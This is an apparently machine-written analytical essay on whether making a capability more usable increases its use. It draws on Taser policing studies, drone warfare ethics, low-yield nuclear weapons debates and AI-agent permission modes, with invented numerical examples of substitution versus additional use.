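# Does making a powerful capability more usable make its use more likely?

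## What it means for a capability to be more usable and more used

Police forces, armies and software companies often change a powerful tool so that it does less harm, costs less, puts its user in less danger or needs less approval. People in several fields have separately asked whether such changes make people use the tool more often. Police researchers worry about "lazy cop syndrome", the habit of using a weapon to end a minor incident quickly. Nuclear strategists disagree about whether smaller warheads make nuclear war more likely or help prevent it. Schulzke and Walsh (2015) pose the question in the subtitle of *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, "Does Reducing the Cost of Conflict Encourage War?" Makers of AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks for someone, face a version of the question when they decide how often an agent must stop and ask for permission.

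A police department gives a Taser, a hand-held weapon that disables a person with an electric current, to an officer who already carries a baton and a gun. She may fire it at a man with a knife whom she would otherwise have shot, at someone she would otherwise have hit with the baton, or at a drunk whom she would otherwise have talked into leaving. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) considers all three possibilities. *Conducted energy devices*, the British College of Policing's official guidance, adds a fourth: the sight of the Taser in its holster may be enough to end a confrontation. Issuing Tasers can have all four effects at once, and nobody can tell how common each will be by examining the device.

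The Taser in this example is an intermediate option, one added between doing nothing (or something mild) and the most harmful option. Much of the disagreement about such options comes from people using "usable" and "used" in different senses.

### The parts of usability

A capability is more usable when the drawbacks of using it, taken together, are smaller for the person deciding whether to use it. For an officer making an arrest, Ba and Grogger count the time the incident takes, the risk of injury to the officer or the subject, and the risk of an administrative sanction. A list that also fits generals, ministers and programmers would include harm to the target, risk to the user, money, time, blame, and the effort of getting approval. Harm to the target counts only to the extent that the person deciding cares about it or expects to be held accountable for it, so the same injury can matter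 a lot to one officer and hardly at all to another.

Each part can change by itself. A smaller nuclear warhead reduces harm to the target, and *The US doesn't need new low-yield nuclear weapons*, in Physics Today, gives the prospect of fewer casualties as one reason to fear that the United States would use it sooner. Drones reduce the risk to the user. Goxho (2026), writing for the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, describes how they let Western states intervene "without the political cost of body bags". Drones can also be cheap. According to Small Wars Journal, most attacks on Russian supply routes in occupied Ukraine use a drone that costs $5,000. The Taser may save time, since persuading a person to cooperate can take a while.

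People are blamed less for an act when nobody admits to it. Britain's National Cyber Force, which attacks the computer systems of hostile states, terrorists and criminals, explains in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) that it generally does not publicly acknowledge its operations. It says that ambiguity makes the operations more effective and that disclosure would help adversaries defend themselves; the reduction in blame is a by-product. Approval can also take less effort. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that an automatic check would replace most requests for a person's approval in new sessions of its programming agent on several subscription plans.

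These burdens do not always rise and fall together. A cyber operation may attract little blame but still need what the National Cyber Force calls "a high degree of planning", sometimes with exact timing. The Taser is a prohibited weapon under British law, and an officer may carry one only after selection, training, accreditation and authorisation by the chief officer. Calling a capability more usable means claiming that the total burden of using it is lower for a particular decision-maker.

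A related term, the threshold for use, means how serious a situation must be before the decision-maker uses a capability. Some thresholds are written down. Chicago's police rules allow officers to use the Taser against people who actively resist or attack, but not against people who comply or resist only passively. American policy reserves nuclear use for "extreme circumstances". *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder* (Donlevy, 2026) quotes this policy to argue against new weapons.

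The threshold for using nuclear weapons can change in practice while declared policy stays the same. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that a review of American nuclear forces would examine "rationally employable, limited options". The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that he and the commander of the nuclear forces also confirmed that the country's declared policy on nuclear use would not change. Donlevy holds that weapons of this kind have a lower threshold for use whatever the policy. Supporters reply that an opponent who believes a limited response is credible will be slower to attack, which would make nuclear use less likely.

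### Five capabilities

A low-yield nuclear weapon has a much smaller explosion than a standard strategic warhead, often a few kilotons, where one kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT. The American W76-2, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, may yield less than 10 kilotons, while the W76-1 it is based on yields about 100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Low-Yield, Submarine-Launched Nuclear Warhead* (2021). "Low" is a relative term, since American yields range from a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield to 80 times that bomb's yield, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *W76-2*. "Tactical" and "nonstrategic" refer more to range and battlefield purpose than to size, though the categories overlap. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has about 1,794 nonstrategic warheads.

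A Taser, which official documents call a conducted energy device, fires probes on thin wires into a person's skin or clothing. The current makes the muscles contract, usually for five seconds at a time, and causes intense pain. The College of Policing rightly calls it "less lethal" rather than non-lethal. People fall and strike their heads, and Ba and Grogger cite official American reports of more than 200 deaths after Taser shocks, though they do not settle how many the shocks caused. Pepper spray and tear gas are also less-lethal weapons.

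Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry weapons and are operated remotely. Some return after a strike, while others explode on their target. These one-way drones increasingly resemble short-range missiles, according to SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*. The Australian Army Research Centre puts the number of countries with armed drones at three in 2010, more than 40 by 2024 and 118 now. The steep final jump suggests that the counts do not all use the same definition.

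Offensive cyber operations are attacks on or through computer networks. They range from knocking a website offline to shutting down a power grid (Devanny, 2020, *The Ethics of Offensive Cyber*). States use them alone or together with physical force, and RUSI, a British defence institute, gives recent US actions in Venezuela and Iran as examples.

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files, run commands and access the network, as well as write text. A permission prompt is the agent's request for a person's approval before it takes an action. A permission mode is the setting that determines which actions need approval and who or what gives it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several modes in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. In accept-edits mode,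 it edits files in its working folder without asking. In plan mode, it normally leaves the user's code alone until the user approves a plan. Auto mode has a second AI model do the review, and bypass mode drops nearly all checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping the checks, which makes it an intermediate option, like the Taser.

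### Four outcomes that disputes confuse

Suppose the officer's whole department receives Tasers. Someone who asks whether force went up could mean any of four things: how often officers use the Taser, how often they use any weapon, how often they use the gun, or how much injury and death results. The second is total use, the number of times anyone uses any option in the class, new or old. The third is use of the most harmful option, which for other capabilities may be a large strategic warhead, a ground invasion, the bombing of a power station, or an agent that runs with its checks switched off.

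Substitution is using the new option where the decision-maker would otherwise have used another, such as firing the Taser at the man with the knife. Additional use is using it where nothing of the kind would otherwise have happened, such as firing it at the drunk in the doorway.

The numbers below are invented. They describe 1,000 confrontations a year in a city without Tasers, then two possible outcomes for the same city a year after Tasers arrive. A Taser use counts as 1 point of harm, a baton use as 2 and a gun use as 50.

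| | Without Tasers | With Tasers, version A | With Tasers, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers use no weapon | 800 | 760 | 710 |
| Taser uses (the new option) | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Baton uses | 180 | 110 | 150 |
| Gun uses (the most harmful option) | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Total use | 200 | 240 | 290 |
| Total harm, in points | 1,360 | 840 | 1,420 |

In version A, officers use the Taser 120 times and use weapons more often overall, yet total harm falls by more than a third. Eighty of the Taser uses replace a baton or a gun, and 40 are additional. In version B, officers also use the Taser 120 times, but only 30 of those uses replace another weapon, always a baton, and harm rises. The number of Taser uses alone therefore doesn't show whether harm rose or fell.

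Almost all of the difference in harm comes from ten shootings. With these weights, one avoided shooting offsets 49 additional Taser uses, so the result depends on the rarest event in the table, which is also the hardest to measure. Ba and Grogger cite a study of the Washington State Patrol, which had 13 uses of firearms in three years of records, too few to support any conclusion. The result also depends on the weights, since someone who thinks a Taser shock is worse than a baton blow would score both versions differently.

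The table also holds the number of confrontations fixed at 1,000. If a Taser on an officer's belt calms people down, or a new weapon deters an enemy from attacking, there will be fewer confrontations, and counting what officers do in each one won't measure that reduction.

Counting how often a capability is used requires a definition of "use". The College of Policing says an officer uses a Taser by drawing it in a way that a person could reasonably see as force, aiming it, making it spark as a warning, or firing it, but not by merely carrying it. On a similar basis, the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025) recorded 33,421 reports involving such devices in the year to March 2025. Officers discharged the device in 8 percent of the reports that stated the type of use, so counting reports gives a figure about thirteen times as high as counting discharges. Each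 report also covers one officer and one person, so two officers who aim at the same man produce two reports.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Substitution and additional use both depend on what would have happened otherwise, which no one observes. Researchers have several ways of getting at it.

In a model, the researcher rates how undesirable each option is to a decision-maker and assumes they choose the least undesirable one. The model shows when an officer would use a Taser instead of a gun, and when they would use one instead of talking. Data are needed to find out how often those conditions hold for real officers.

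A randomised trial assigns the new option by chance, so the groups should differ in little else. Ba and Grogger describe a small training experiment in which 32 officers had Tasers along with their usual weapons and another 32 had only the usual ones. But officers may behave differently in training, where they know nobody will die, than they would on the street.

Policy changes let researchers study real decisions without random assignment. Until March 2010, the Chicago Police Department issued Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers; then it gave about 400 to patrol officers. Ba and Grogger compare how patrol officers' use of force changed with how the sergeants' changed, a method called difference-in-differences. They use the sergeants to estimate how the patrol officers' use of force would have changed without the new Tasers, which works only if crime, training and everything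 else affected both groups alike. The method also needs a group that the change doesn't reach, and none remained when Chicago bought a new Taser model in 2012 and required all officers to recertify.

Nobody can run a trial of nuclear war, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Researchers therefore use wargames, in which players act as leaders in an invented crisis, and surveys that ask people what they would approve. They can change one feature, such as the size of the warhead, and keep the rest of the scenario the same. But neither method puts participants in a real leader's position, since the strikes players order kill no one and members of the public who approve of a strike will never have to order it.

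Historical records contain decisions that had real consequences, but many things change at the same time. Reported Taser use in England and Wales doubled between the year to March 2018 and the year to March 2021, and the Home Office attributes the rise to more trained officers, more devices and better recording. Secrecy makes cyber operations even harder to study, because if a government does not acknowledge them, the public record will lean towards those that someone discovered or chose to reveal.

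Usage logs from the software itself let the developer of an AI agent count permission prompts and users' answers on a far larger scale than any police trial. But users can choose their own permission mode, and those who turn the checks off may be doing different work from those who keep them on. The sample can also be narrow. When Anthropic compared harm under different modes, it examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Approval logs also don't record whether the user read the command before approving it.

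## How a cheaper or milder option changes one decision-maker's choice

Ba and Grogger consider how a Taser might change an officer's behaviour, starting with an officer who has no Taser and wants to arrest someone. She can talk him into it, use a low level of force such as grabbing him, or use a high level such as shooting him. Each option could have bad consequences for her, which are weighted by multiplying the severity of each by its probability. Chicago's oversight agency, for example, was supposed to investigate every Taser discharge, but from 2009 it lacked the resources and investigated only those involving serious injury, death, a minor or someone aged 65 or over. Officers therefore faced little risk of a sanction for an ordinary Taser shock, however strict the rules were.

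The officer picks the option with the best expected outcome. Under certain conditions, this means she talks to people who barely resist, grabs those who resist more, and shoots only those who resist most.

If the officer also has a Taser, she will prefer it to the gun unless resistance is very high, because it is less likely to kill the man and less likely to get her accused of excessive force. It may also put her at less risk of injury than grabbing him would, and it may be quicker than talking. The Taser can therefore replace any of the three other options in some cases. This account explains "lazy cop syndrome" without assuming any special psychology, as the lazy cop is simply an officer who would rather use a Taser than spend ten more minutes talking.

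### A worked example

Ba and Grogger put no numbers on these costs, but invented ones can illustrate the theory. This example leaves out the low-force option to keep the arithmetic short, so at first the decision-maker can only do nothing or use a harsh option. The severity of a situation, *r*, ranges from 0 to 10, and every level is equally common. Doing nothing costs her *r*, while the harsh option always costs her 8. She therefore uses the harsh option when *r* is above 8, which is 20 percent of the time.

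Then she gets a new option that costs her 2 + 2*r*/3. The cost rises with severity, perhaps because a milder tool is more likely to fail against a determined opponent. At severity 7, doing nothing costs 7 and the new option costs about 6.7, so she now acts where she used to hold back. At severity 9.5, the new option costs about 8.3, and she still prefers the harsh one. The new option costs the same as doing nothing at severity 6 and the same as the harsh option at severity 9, so she chooses it between those two points.

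| Severity | Share of cases | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 60% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 to 8 | 20% | Nothing | New option |
| 8 to 9 | 10% | Harsh option | New option |
| 9 to 10 | 10% | Harsh option | Harsh option |

Use of the harsh option halves, from 20 to 10 percent of cases, but total use doubles, from 20 to 40 percent. Supporters and critics of the new option can therefore each cite an accurate figure.

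Whether total harm rises or falls depends on how much harm each use of the new option does. Suppose the harsh option does 10 units of harm per use, and its uses fall from 20 to 10 in every 100 cases once the new option is available. Harm from the harsh option then falls from 200 units to 100. If the new option is used 30 times in those 100 cases, total harm falls only if those uses average less than about 3.3 units each.

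In general, a new option reduces total harm only if the ratio of its harm to the harsh option's harm is smaller than the share of its uses that replace the harsh option. Here that share is a third. If it were nine in ten, an option almost as harmful as the old one would still reduce total harm, but if it were one in fifty, the new option would have to do less than a fiftieth of the harm.

Suppose the new option does 3 units of harm per use. Total harm then falls slightly, from 200 to 190. But if the fixed part of the new option's cost drops from 2 to 1, the decision-maker uses the new option whenever severity is above 3. She never uses the harsh option, because even at severity 10 the new one costs her less than 8. She now uses the new option 70 times at 3 units of harm each, so total harm is 210, more than the 200 before the new option existed.

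This happens because there are eventually no harsh uses left to replace. As the fixed cost falls from about 2.7, where nobody would use the new option, to about 1.3, each harsh use that disappears comes with two additional uses of the new option, which slightly reduces total harm under these harm figures. Below 1.3 no harsh uses remain, so lowering the fixed cost further can only add uses of the new option. Evidence that a milder option reduced harm when it was first introduced therefore doesn't show that making it even easier to use would reduce harm further.

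Average harm per use is a poor guide to total harm. In the version where total harm rises, the average falls from 10 units to 3. Ba and Grogger point out that most studies of Tasers measure injuries per incident, and that total injuries can rise while that rate falls. They cite the Washington State Patrol, which recorded 269 uses of force in the year before it adopted Tasers and 469 in the year after. Nobody claims that Tasers caused the whole increase, but if they did, injuries per incident would have to drop by about 43 percent to keep total injuries level.

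Some additional use is hard to avoid. At severity 8 the decision-maker is indifferent between doing nothing and using the harsh option, so a new option that beats the harsh one just above 8 will also beat doing nothing just below it. Someone who wants substitution alone has to make the new option less attractive below 8, for example by penalizing its use there. With an effective penalty, she would use the new option in only 10 cases out of 100, always in place of the harsh one. Chicago's rule against using Tasers on people who resist only passively works this way if officers expect someone to enforce it.

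Ord (2014), in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*, suggests a similar rule for war: a military doctrine could forbid drones for targeted killing but allow them to replace bombers. Drones can fly closer to their targets than bombers because there is no pilot to lose, so he thinks a drone strike that replaces a bombing raid probably spares civilians. In Pakistan, though, the United States has mainly used drones to kill particular people. Soldiers, police or covert teams traditionally did that job, and they can plausibly identify a target better. But Ord also cites figures that suggest otherwise. In one compilation covering Pakistan from 2004 to 2010, drone strikes killed 17 intended targets for every civilian, compared with 4 for Pakistan's special forces and 3 for its army. If those figures are right, drones were the milder option there too, and a doctrine that replaced them with soldiers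 would have led to more civilian deaths.

### When someone else pays

In the example, the cost to the decision-maker and the harm to other people can change independently. Moral hazard, an insurance term, means taking more risks, or acting more often, because someone else or nobody bears the cost. In *Drone Warfare*, the philosopher Kaag and the political scientist Kreps (2014) apply the idea to remote killing. They argue that policymakers and soldiers who don't have to worry about the consequences of a strike gradually take more risks, and that the convenience of a strike distracts them from whether it is right. A democratic government that uses drones avoids publicity about its own dead and needn't decide what to do with prisoners. Kaag and Kreps call this "a loophole in Kant's democratic peace theory", the theory that democracies are slow to go to war because the citizens who would bear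 the burdens of war have a say.

Taking the pilot out of an aircraft could be the change from 2 to 1 in the worked example. The user's risk falls by one unit, but each strike does as much harm as before.

But lower expense or risk can make people act more often without making them more reckless. Walsh and Schulzke, in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), explain that moral hazard would also lead people to support wars that are less likely to succeed, or attacks for which a peaceful alternative exists, because the damage falls on foreigners. Their survey experiment found no sign of this in American public opinion. However, Kaag and Kreps were writing about the people who order strikes, not the public.

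In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci doubts that soldiers' safety is what makes drones so easy to use. He cites a May 2013 speech in which President Obama defended drone strikes by warning that conventional operations would lead people to see Americans as "occupying armies" and might set off an international crisis. Obama's argument was about how other countries would react and hardly touched on American casualties. Di Nucci adds that drone operations are harder for journalists to cover and subject to looser legal procedures. If he is right, a country could find war easier to wage while losing more of its own people, for example because strikes provoked terrorist attacks on its civilians. He acknowledges that he offers no evidence that this has happened. Still, counting only casualties could miss most of the effect, because drones may make war easier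 mainly through greater secrecy and milder diplomatic reactions.

Drones also remove the burden of holding prisoners. McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, observes that the Obama administration liked weapons that carried no risk of leaving it with "detainees", who had become a political liability. A government that kills a man it would otherwise have captured has replaced a milder option with a harsher one. Substitution can go in either direction, though people tend to picture it as a step down from something worse. Ba and Grogger's officer, for instance, can move up from grabbing someone to using the Taser.

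### The pull of the middle option

A person who always picks the cheapest option obeys regularity, the principle that adding an option to a menu can't make anyone more likely to choose one that was already there. Real people sometimes violate this principle, partly because of the compromise effect, a tendency to favour the middle option.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose between products that differed on two features, such as calculators where those with more functions were also more likely to need repair. He changed the menus so that the same product was sometimes in the middle and sometimes at one end. When a calculator with 16 functions was the simplest of three, 26 percent chose it, compared with 48 percent when it was in the middle. Across 11 such comparisons, a product's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it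 was the middle option, and the difference was statistically significant in nine.

The effect appeared even when the option at the end of the range was out of stock. Students could buy a battery that lasted 12 hours or one that lasted 14 hours but was more likely to corrode. When the menu also showed an unavailable 10-hour battery, 66 percent chose the 12-hour one, compared with 40 percent when it showed an unavailable 16-hour battery.

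Simonson thought that people choose the middle option because it is safe from criticism. He asked 100 other students how a class would judge each choice, and they expected less criticism of middle options, though they didn't think them easier to justify. This fits the officer's calculation fairly well, since blame is one of the drawbacks she weighs. But her blame for using a weapon then depends on which other weapons she had, whereas in the worked example each option's drawbacks don't depend on the other options. Simonson also predicted a stronger effect among students who expected to defend their choices in class. A pilot study found this, but in the main experiment the difference was only 2.6 points, small enough to be due to chance.

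A Taser lies between talking and shooting, and a low-yield warhead lies between conventional bombs and a much larger nuclear one. If the compromise effect, the tendency to favor a middle option, applies to these choices, people will choose such weapons more often than the options' drawbacks alone would lead them to. Adding a more extreme option might also make an existing weapon look moderate.

The research gives less support to that second possibility. *Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations on the compromise effect and two related effects. Adding an option reliably changed the relative popularity of the existing options, but the compromise effect only weakly raised the total share of people who chose the middle one. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 effects of this kind and found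 that the compromise effect was one of the two with the most solid support under realistic conditions. But the most common weakness in the tests was that participants' choices had no economic consequences, and the review is about shopping. A leader whose staff give her a list of three military responses is in a position somewhat like that of Simonson's students. An officer in a scuffle has no such list, so there is little reason to expect the effect to matter much to her.

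### Habit, training and weapons that work together

In the model, the officer weighs her options afresh every time, but a real officer who has ended several arguments quickly with a Taser may use it in the next one out of habit. If habit leads the decision-maker in the worked example to use the new option from severity 4 upwards instead of 6, 40 of its 50 uses are additional. Total harm then falls only if each use does less than 2 units of harm, compared with 3.3 before.

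Training can instead reduce Taser use by changing what officers believe about the risks. The Taser's manufacturer added material on heart, lung and metabolic risks to its training in May 2010, and material on officers' personal liability for excessive force in July 2011. After Chicago's officers recertified in 2012, Taser use fell sharply, and Ba and Grogger found that a larger share of the remaining uses replaced other kinds of force.

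A general warning about the device might not increase the share of its uses that replace the harsh option. If training simply raised the fixed cost of the new option from 2 to 2.5, the decision-maker would use it in 7.5 percent of cases instead of 30, but she would use the harsh option in 17.5 percent instead of 10. A third of the new option's uses would still replace the harsh one. To raise that share, training has to make officers more reluctant to use the device in minor incidents than in serious ones. Lessons on legal liability might do this, since a shock is hardest to defend in court when the person barely resisted.

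So far the new option has only competed with the harsh one, but it can also make the harsh one easier to use. Walsh and Schulzke describe how drones could find targets for artillery, or for crewed aircraft carrying heavier bombs. They called this speculative for American forces at the time, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who expects drones to replace heavier weapons. Suppose the new option lowers the cost of the harsh one from 8 to 7. The decision-maker then switches to the harsh option at severity 7.5 and uses it in 25 percent of cases, up from 20 percent before the new option existed. Total harm rises even if the new option itself hurts nobody. A drop of only about 0.7 in the harsh option's cost would cancel the whole reduction in harsh use that the new option would otherwise bring.

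A milder weapon can make a worse one easier to use, and of all the effects the simple model leaves out, this one can make its prediction most wrong. Moral hazard and habit increase the number of additional uses, but a mild enough weapon can still reduce overall harm. If the weapon's main effect is to make a worse one easier to use, however, no degree of mildness makes up for that.

### Whether a lower threshold is a bad thing

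All of these sums include the harm an option does but leave out the harm it prevents. In the worked example, the 20 additional uses occur at severities between 6 and 8, in situations where the decision-maker used to do nothing while someone may have been suffering.

Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argued in 2013 that drones, by lowering the threshold for war, could as easily enable just wars as unjust ones, an argument Di Nucci examines at length. They say that fear of losing soldiers helped keep the Clinton administration out of Rwanda during the genocide and made the intervention in Kosovo less effective at stopping atrocities. Weapons that put no soldiers at risk might have changed both decisions. Ord accepts that if some wars are good to join, lowering the threshold for war is less bad than it looks. In *The Moral Hazard of Inaction in War* (2016), Charles Dunlap, a retired American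 general, applied the language of moral hazard to holding back, and complained that American policy demanded a "near certainty" before drone strikes that went far beyond what the law requires.

Counting prevented harm can change the result of the example. A new option that does 4 units of harm fails the earlier test, because total harm rises from 200 to 220. But if the 20 additional uses prevent more than 1 unit of harm each on average, the total falls below 200, assuming the new option works as well as the harsh one where it replaces it. An additional use can therefore do more harm than it prevents, as long as the harm prevented by all the additional uses, plus the harm avoided by replacing harsh uses, outweighs the harm the additional uses do.

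Whether these uses prevent any harm depends on what makes up "severity", meaning how bad inaction seems to the person deciding. For an officer facing a man with a knife, inaction mostly endangers the people nearby, and acting removes that danger. For an officer tired of arguing with a drunk, inaction mostly takes up her own time. The two situations have the same severity in the model if they matter equally to the officer, but the shock prevents harm only in the first.

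In a debate about drones, the peace scholar David Cortright wrote that "any development that makes war appear to be easier or cheaper is deeply troubling." Benjamin Wittes and Ritika Singh replied in Brookings' *Drones Are a Challenge and an Opportunity*, accusing him of opposing weapons chiefly because they make military force effective, even though they promise unprecedented protection for civilians. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), Cortright answered that he had nothing against keeping troops safe, but worried that having drones available would weaken moral and political constraints on going to war. On this view, the danger and expense of using force help restrain the user, so a weapon that removes them also removes a restraint.

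Ord extends the argument about drones to ambulances and blood transfusions, which also reduce the harm war does to the side that has them and so have probably led to more wars. He thinks this is a good argument, but that people notice it only when a technology already seems sinister. Under conscription, voters and politicians with children of military age have more to lose from war, so abolishing it may also mean more wars. George Orwell argued in 1944 that sparing civilians from bombing was one of the things that made modern war possible, because people would not support a war that reached them.

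How much a lower cost increases the number of wars depends on elasticity, which here is the percentage change in the number of wars divided by the percentage change in their cost. Ord says that elasticities are typically between 0 and 1, but he has no estimate for war. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, the only cost that counts is a country's own losses, and a new weapon halves those losses per war. The country then fights 25 percent more wars but loses over a third fewer of its own people in total. The people it fights also go through 25 percent more wars, so they are worse off unless each war does them at least a fifth less harm than before. Wittes and Singh's point about protecting civilians therefore bears on Cortright's worry only if the protection is large enough to make up for the extra wars.

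The argument for letting the threshold fall also requires the new uses to include a fair number of humanitarian interventions in cases like Rwanda, which is doubtful. In Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, Americans gave humanitarian missions little support whichever weapon the military used, so fear of casualties can't be the only thing that prevents them. Counting just and unjust wars afterwards may not settle the matter either. Di Nucci notes that much of the violence that drones make easier, such as targeted killing, doesn't count as war in the traditional sense, whereas humanitarian interventions may still look like ordinary wars. If so, the count would make drones look better than they are.

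The most useful question about a restraint is whether it discourages bad uses more than good ones. Fear of casualties can stop a rescue as easily as an invasion. McMahan identifies a more selective restraint. Until recently, a government that wanted to fight an unjust war had to persuade many soldiers that they were doing nothing wrong. He considers weapons that pose no risk to their operators clearly good when used in a just war, although they may also weaken the deterrence of aggression. He is more troubled by weapons that could launch themselves and choose their own targets, because a few leaders could then fight without anyone else's consent. An ordinary drone still needs an operator, who can refuse. A government with enough autonomous weapons would escape a restraint that mainly hinders unjust wars, and the argument that restraints also prevent some just wars does little to justify that.

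## How an opponent's response changes the prediction: the dispute over low-yield nuclear weapons

In the worked example, serious situations arose equally often whatever options the decision-maker had. Nuclear strategists can't assume this, because an opponent creates most of the situations they worry about and knows roughly what weapons the other side has. If a new weapon deters the opponent often enough, a country could be more willing to use nuclear weapons when challenged and still use them less often.

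The chance that a country uses a nuclear weapon equals the chance that an opponent challenges it, times the chance that it responds with a nuclear weapon when challenged. Suppose the chance of a challenge over some period is 20 percent. The country has only very large warheads, which its leaders would be willing to use in 5 percent of challenges. The chance of use is 20 percent times 5 percent, or 1 percent. Then the country gets a smaller warhead, and its leaders become willing to use it in 40 percent of challenges. If the opponent behaves as before, the chance of use rises to 8 percent. Use becomes less likely than before only if the chance of a challenge falls below 2.5 percent.

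Willingness to respond rose eightfold, so use becomes rarer only if challenges fall by more than seven-eighths. When willingness rises less, challenges don't have to fall as far. If the leaders had already been willing to respond in 35 percent of challenges and that rose to 40 percent, use would become rarer once the chance of a challenge fell from 20 percent to below 17.5 percent.

Challenges might not fall, because the opponent now faces a punishment that is more likely but milder. Suppose a large strike would do the opponent 100 units of damage and a small one 20. The expected damage from a challenge rises from 5 units (a 5 percent chance of 100) to 8 (a 40 percent chance of 20), so the opponent has more reason to hold back. But if the small strike did only 10 units of damage, the expected damage would fall to 4, and the new warhead would encourage challenges while also making a nuclear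 response more likely.

The prediction also depends on the kind of challenge. A nuclear response to a tank invasion would be the first nuclear use of the war, but a response to a small nuclear strike would come after the war had already turned nuclear. Suppose the smaller warhead halves the chance of such a strike, from 20 percent to 10. The country's own chance of using a nuclear weapon rises from 1 percent to 4, while the chance that anyone uses one falls by half. Supporters of low-yield weapons mostly have an opponent's nuclear strike in mind, while critics often worry about a conventional invasion.

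### From massive retaliation to limited options

In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, said that the United States would deter aggression chiefly through "massive retaliatory power". Relying on this threat was cheaper than keeping large armies everywhere, but the threat became harder to believe as the Soviet Union acquired the means to destroy American cities in return.

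Paul Nitze, who had run the State Department's planning staff under President Truman, proposed "graduated deterrence" in 1956. He wanted the West to limit the weapons, targets and area of a war to the minimum needed to achieve its aims. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had argued in 1954 that hydrogen bombs on both sides made unlimited war senseless, so countries would have to find ways to fight limited wars. By 1966 he was defending small nuclear weapons in Europe as a deterrent to Soviet attack, and he doubted that using one would automatically lead to all-out war.

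The economist Thomas Schelling argued instead that a small nuclear strike frightens an opponent more through the risk of a larger war than through its damage. A government can't credibly promise to start a war that would destroy it for the sake of a distant ally, but it can credibly take a step that might escalate, which Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". An opponent who felt sure that the war would stay small would therefore have less to fear. Schelling also thought that both sides could recognise the line between conventional and nuclear weapons as a place to stop, and that even the smallest nuclear explosion would erase it. Today's supporters and critics of low-yield weapons each rely on one of these two arguments.

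Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, promoted flexible response. He wanted stronger conventional forces so that NATO would not have to use nuclear weapons early. In 1962 he also suggested that the United States might spare Soviet cities at the start of a nuclear war, to give Moscow a reason to spare American ones. NATO adopted a version of flexible response in 1967. McNamara later lost any faith he had in limited nuclear war, and wrote in 1983 that nuclear weapons had no military purpose except to deter an opponent from using them.

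In January 1974 another defense secretary, James Schlesinger, announced that the United States would plan smaller strikes on selected targets, to give a president something between all-out war and no nuclear response. These plans became known as limited nuclear options. The war plans seem to have changed more slowly than the doctrine. General John Hyten, who took over the nuclear forces in 2016, said in 2017 that the plan he had worked with about 20 years earlier had "no flexibility" and was "massively destructive". The range of options he found on his return surprised him.

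Older small nuclear weapons had practical drawbacks, separate from questions of doctrine. In *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks*, Ford (2020) introduced a State Department paper that makes the fullest official case for the new submarine warhead. He acknowledged that NATO studies and wargames in the late 1970s and early 1980s had found that nuclear weapons placed close to the front deterred little. Enemy troops could overrun them, and commanders could lose control of them. A warhead on a submarine avoids those problems, which is one reason supporters consider it an improvement on nuclear artillery and land mines.

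### The submarine warhead and the cruise missile

Proposals for a low-yield warhead for long-range missiles predate Donald Trump's presidency. A project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended such a warhead in 2015, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, did the same after the 2016 election. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, adopted the proposal. The warhead's stated purpose was to deny opponents "any mistaken confidence" that a limited nuclear attack would give them an advantage.

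The W76-2 was quick to make because it is a modified version of an existing warhead, the W76-1. In the W76-1, a small first explosion sets off a much larger second one, and the W76-2 has only the first. Congress gave $65 million for the warhead in 2019 and $10 million in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. House Democrats tried to block the warhead, but the Republican Senate would not agree. The submarine USS Tennessee carried the first ones into the Atlantic in the last weeks of 2019, and the Pentagon confirmed the deployment in February 2020.

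The Federation of American Scientists' *US Deploys New Low-Yield Nuclear Submarine Warhead* puts the new warhead's yield at about 5 kilotons and the number made at about 50. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the whole American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. One or two of the 20 missiles on a submarine carry the small warhead, and the rest carry warheads of 90 or 455 kilotons. The area that a blast wrecks grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a 5-kiloton explosion has an eighteenth of the yield of a 90-kiloton one but wrecks about a seventh of the area.

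The W76-2 was still in the arsenal in September 2026. The 2018 review's other proposed weapon was a nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines, which the Biden administration tried to cancel after its own review in 2022. According to *存在核攻击误判风险，美海军核巡航导弹项目争议不断* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, the administration reasoned that the W76-2 already provided a flexible low-yield option. Congress kept the programme going, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025) recounts, and has told the Navy to have the missile in service by 2032.

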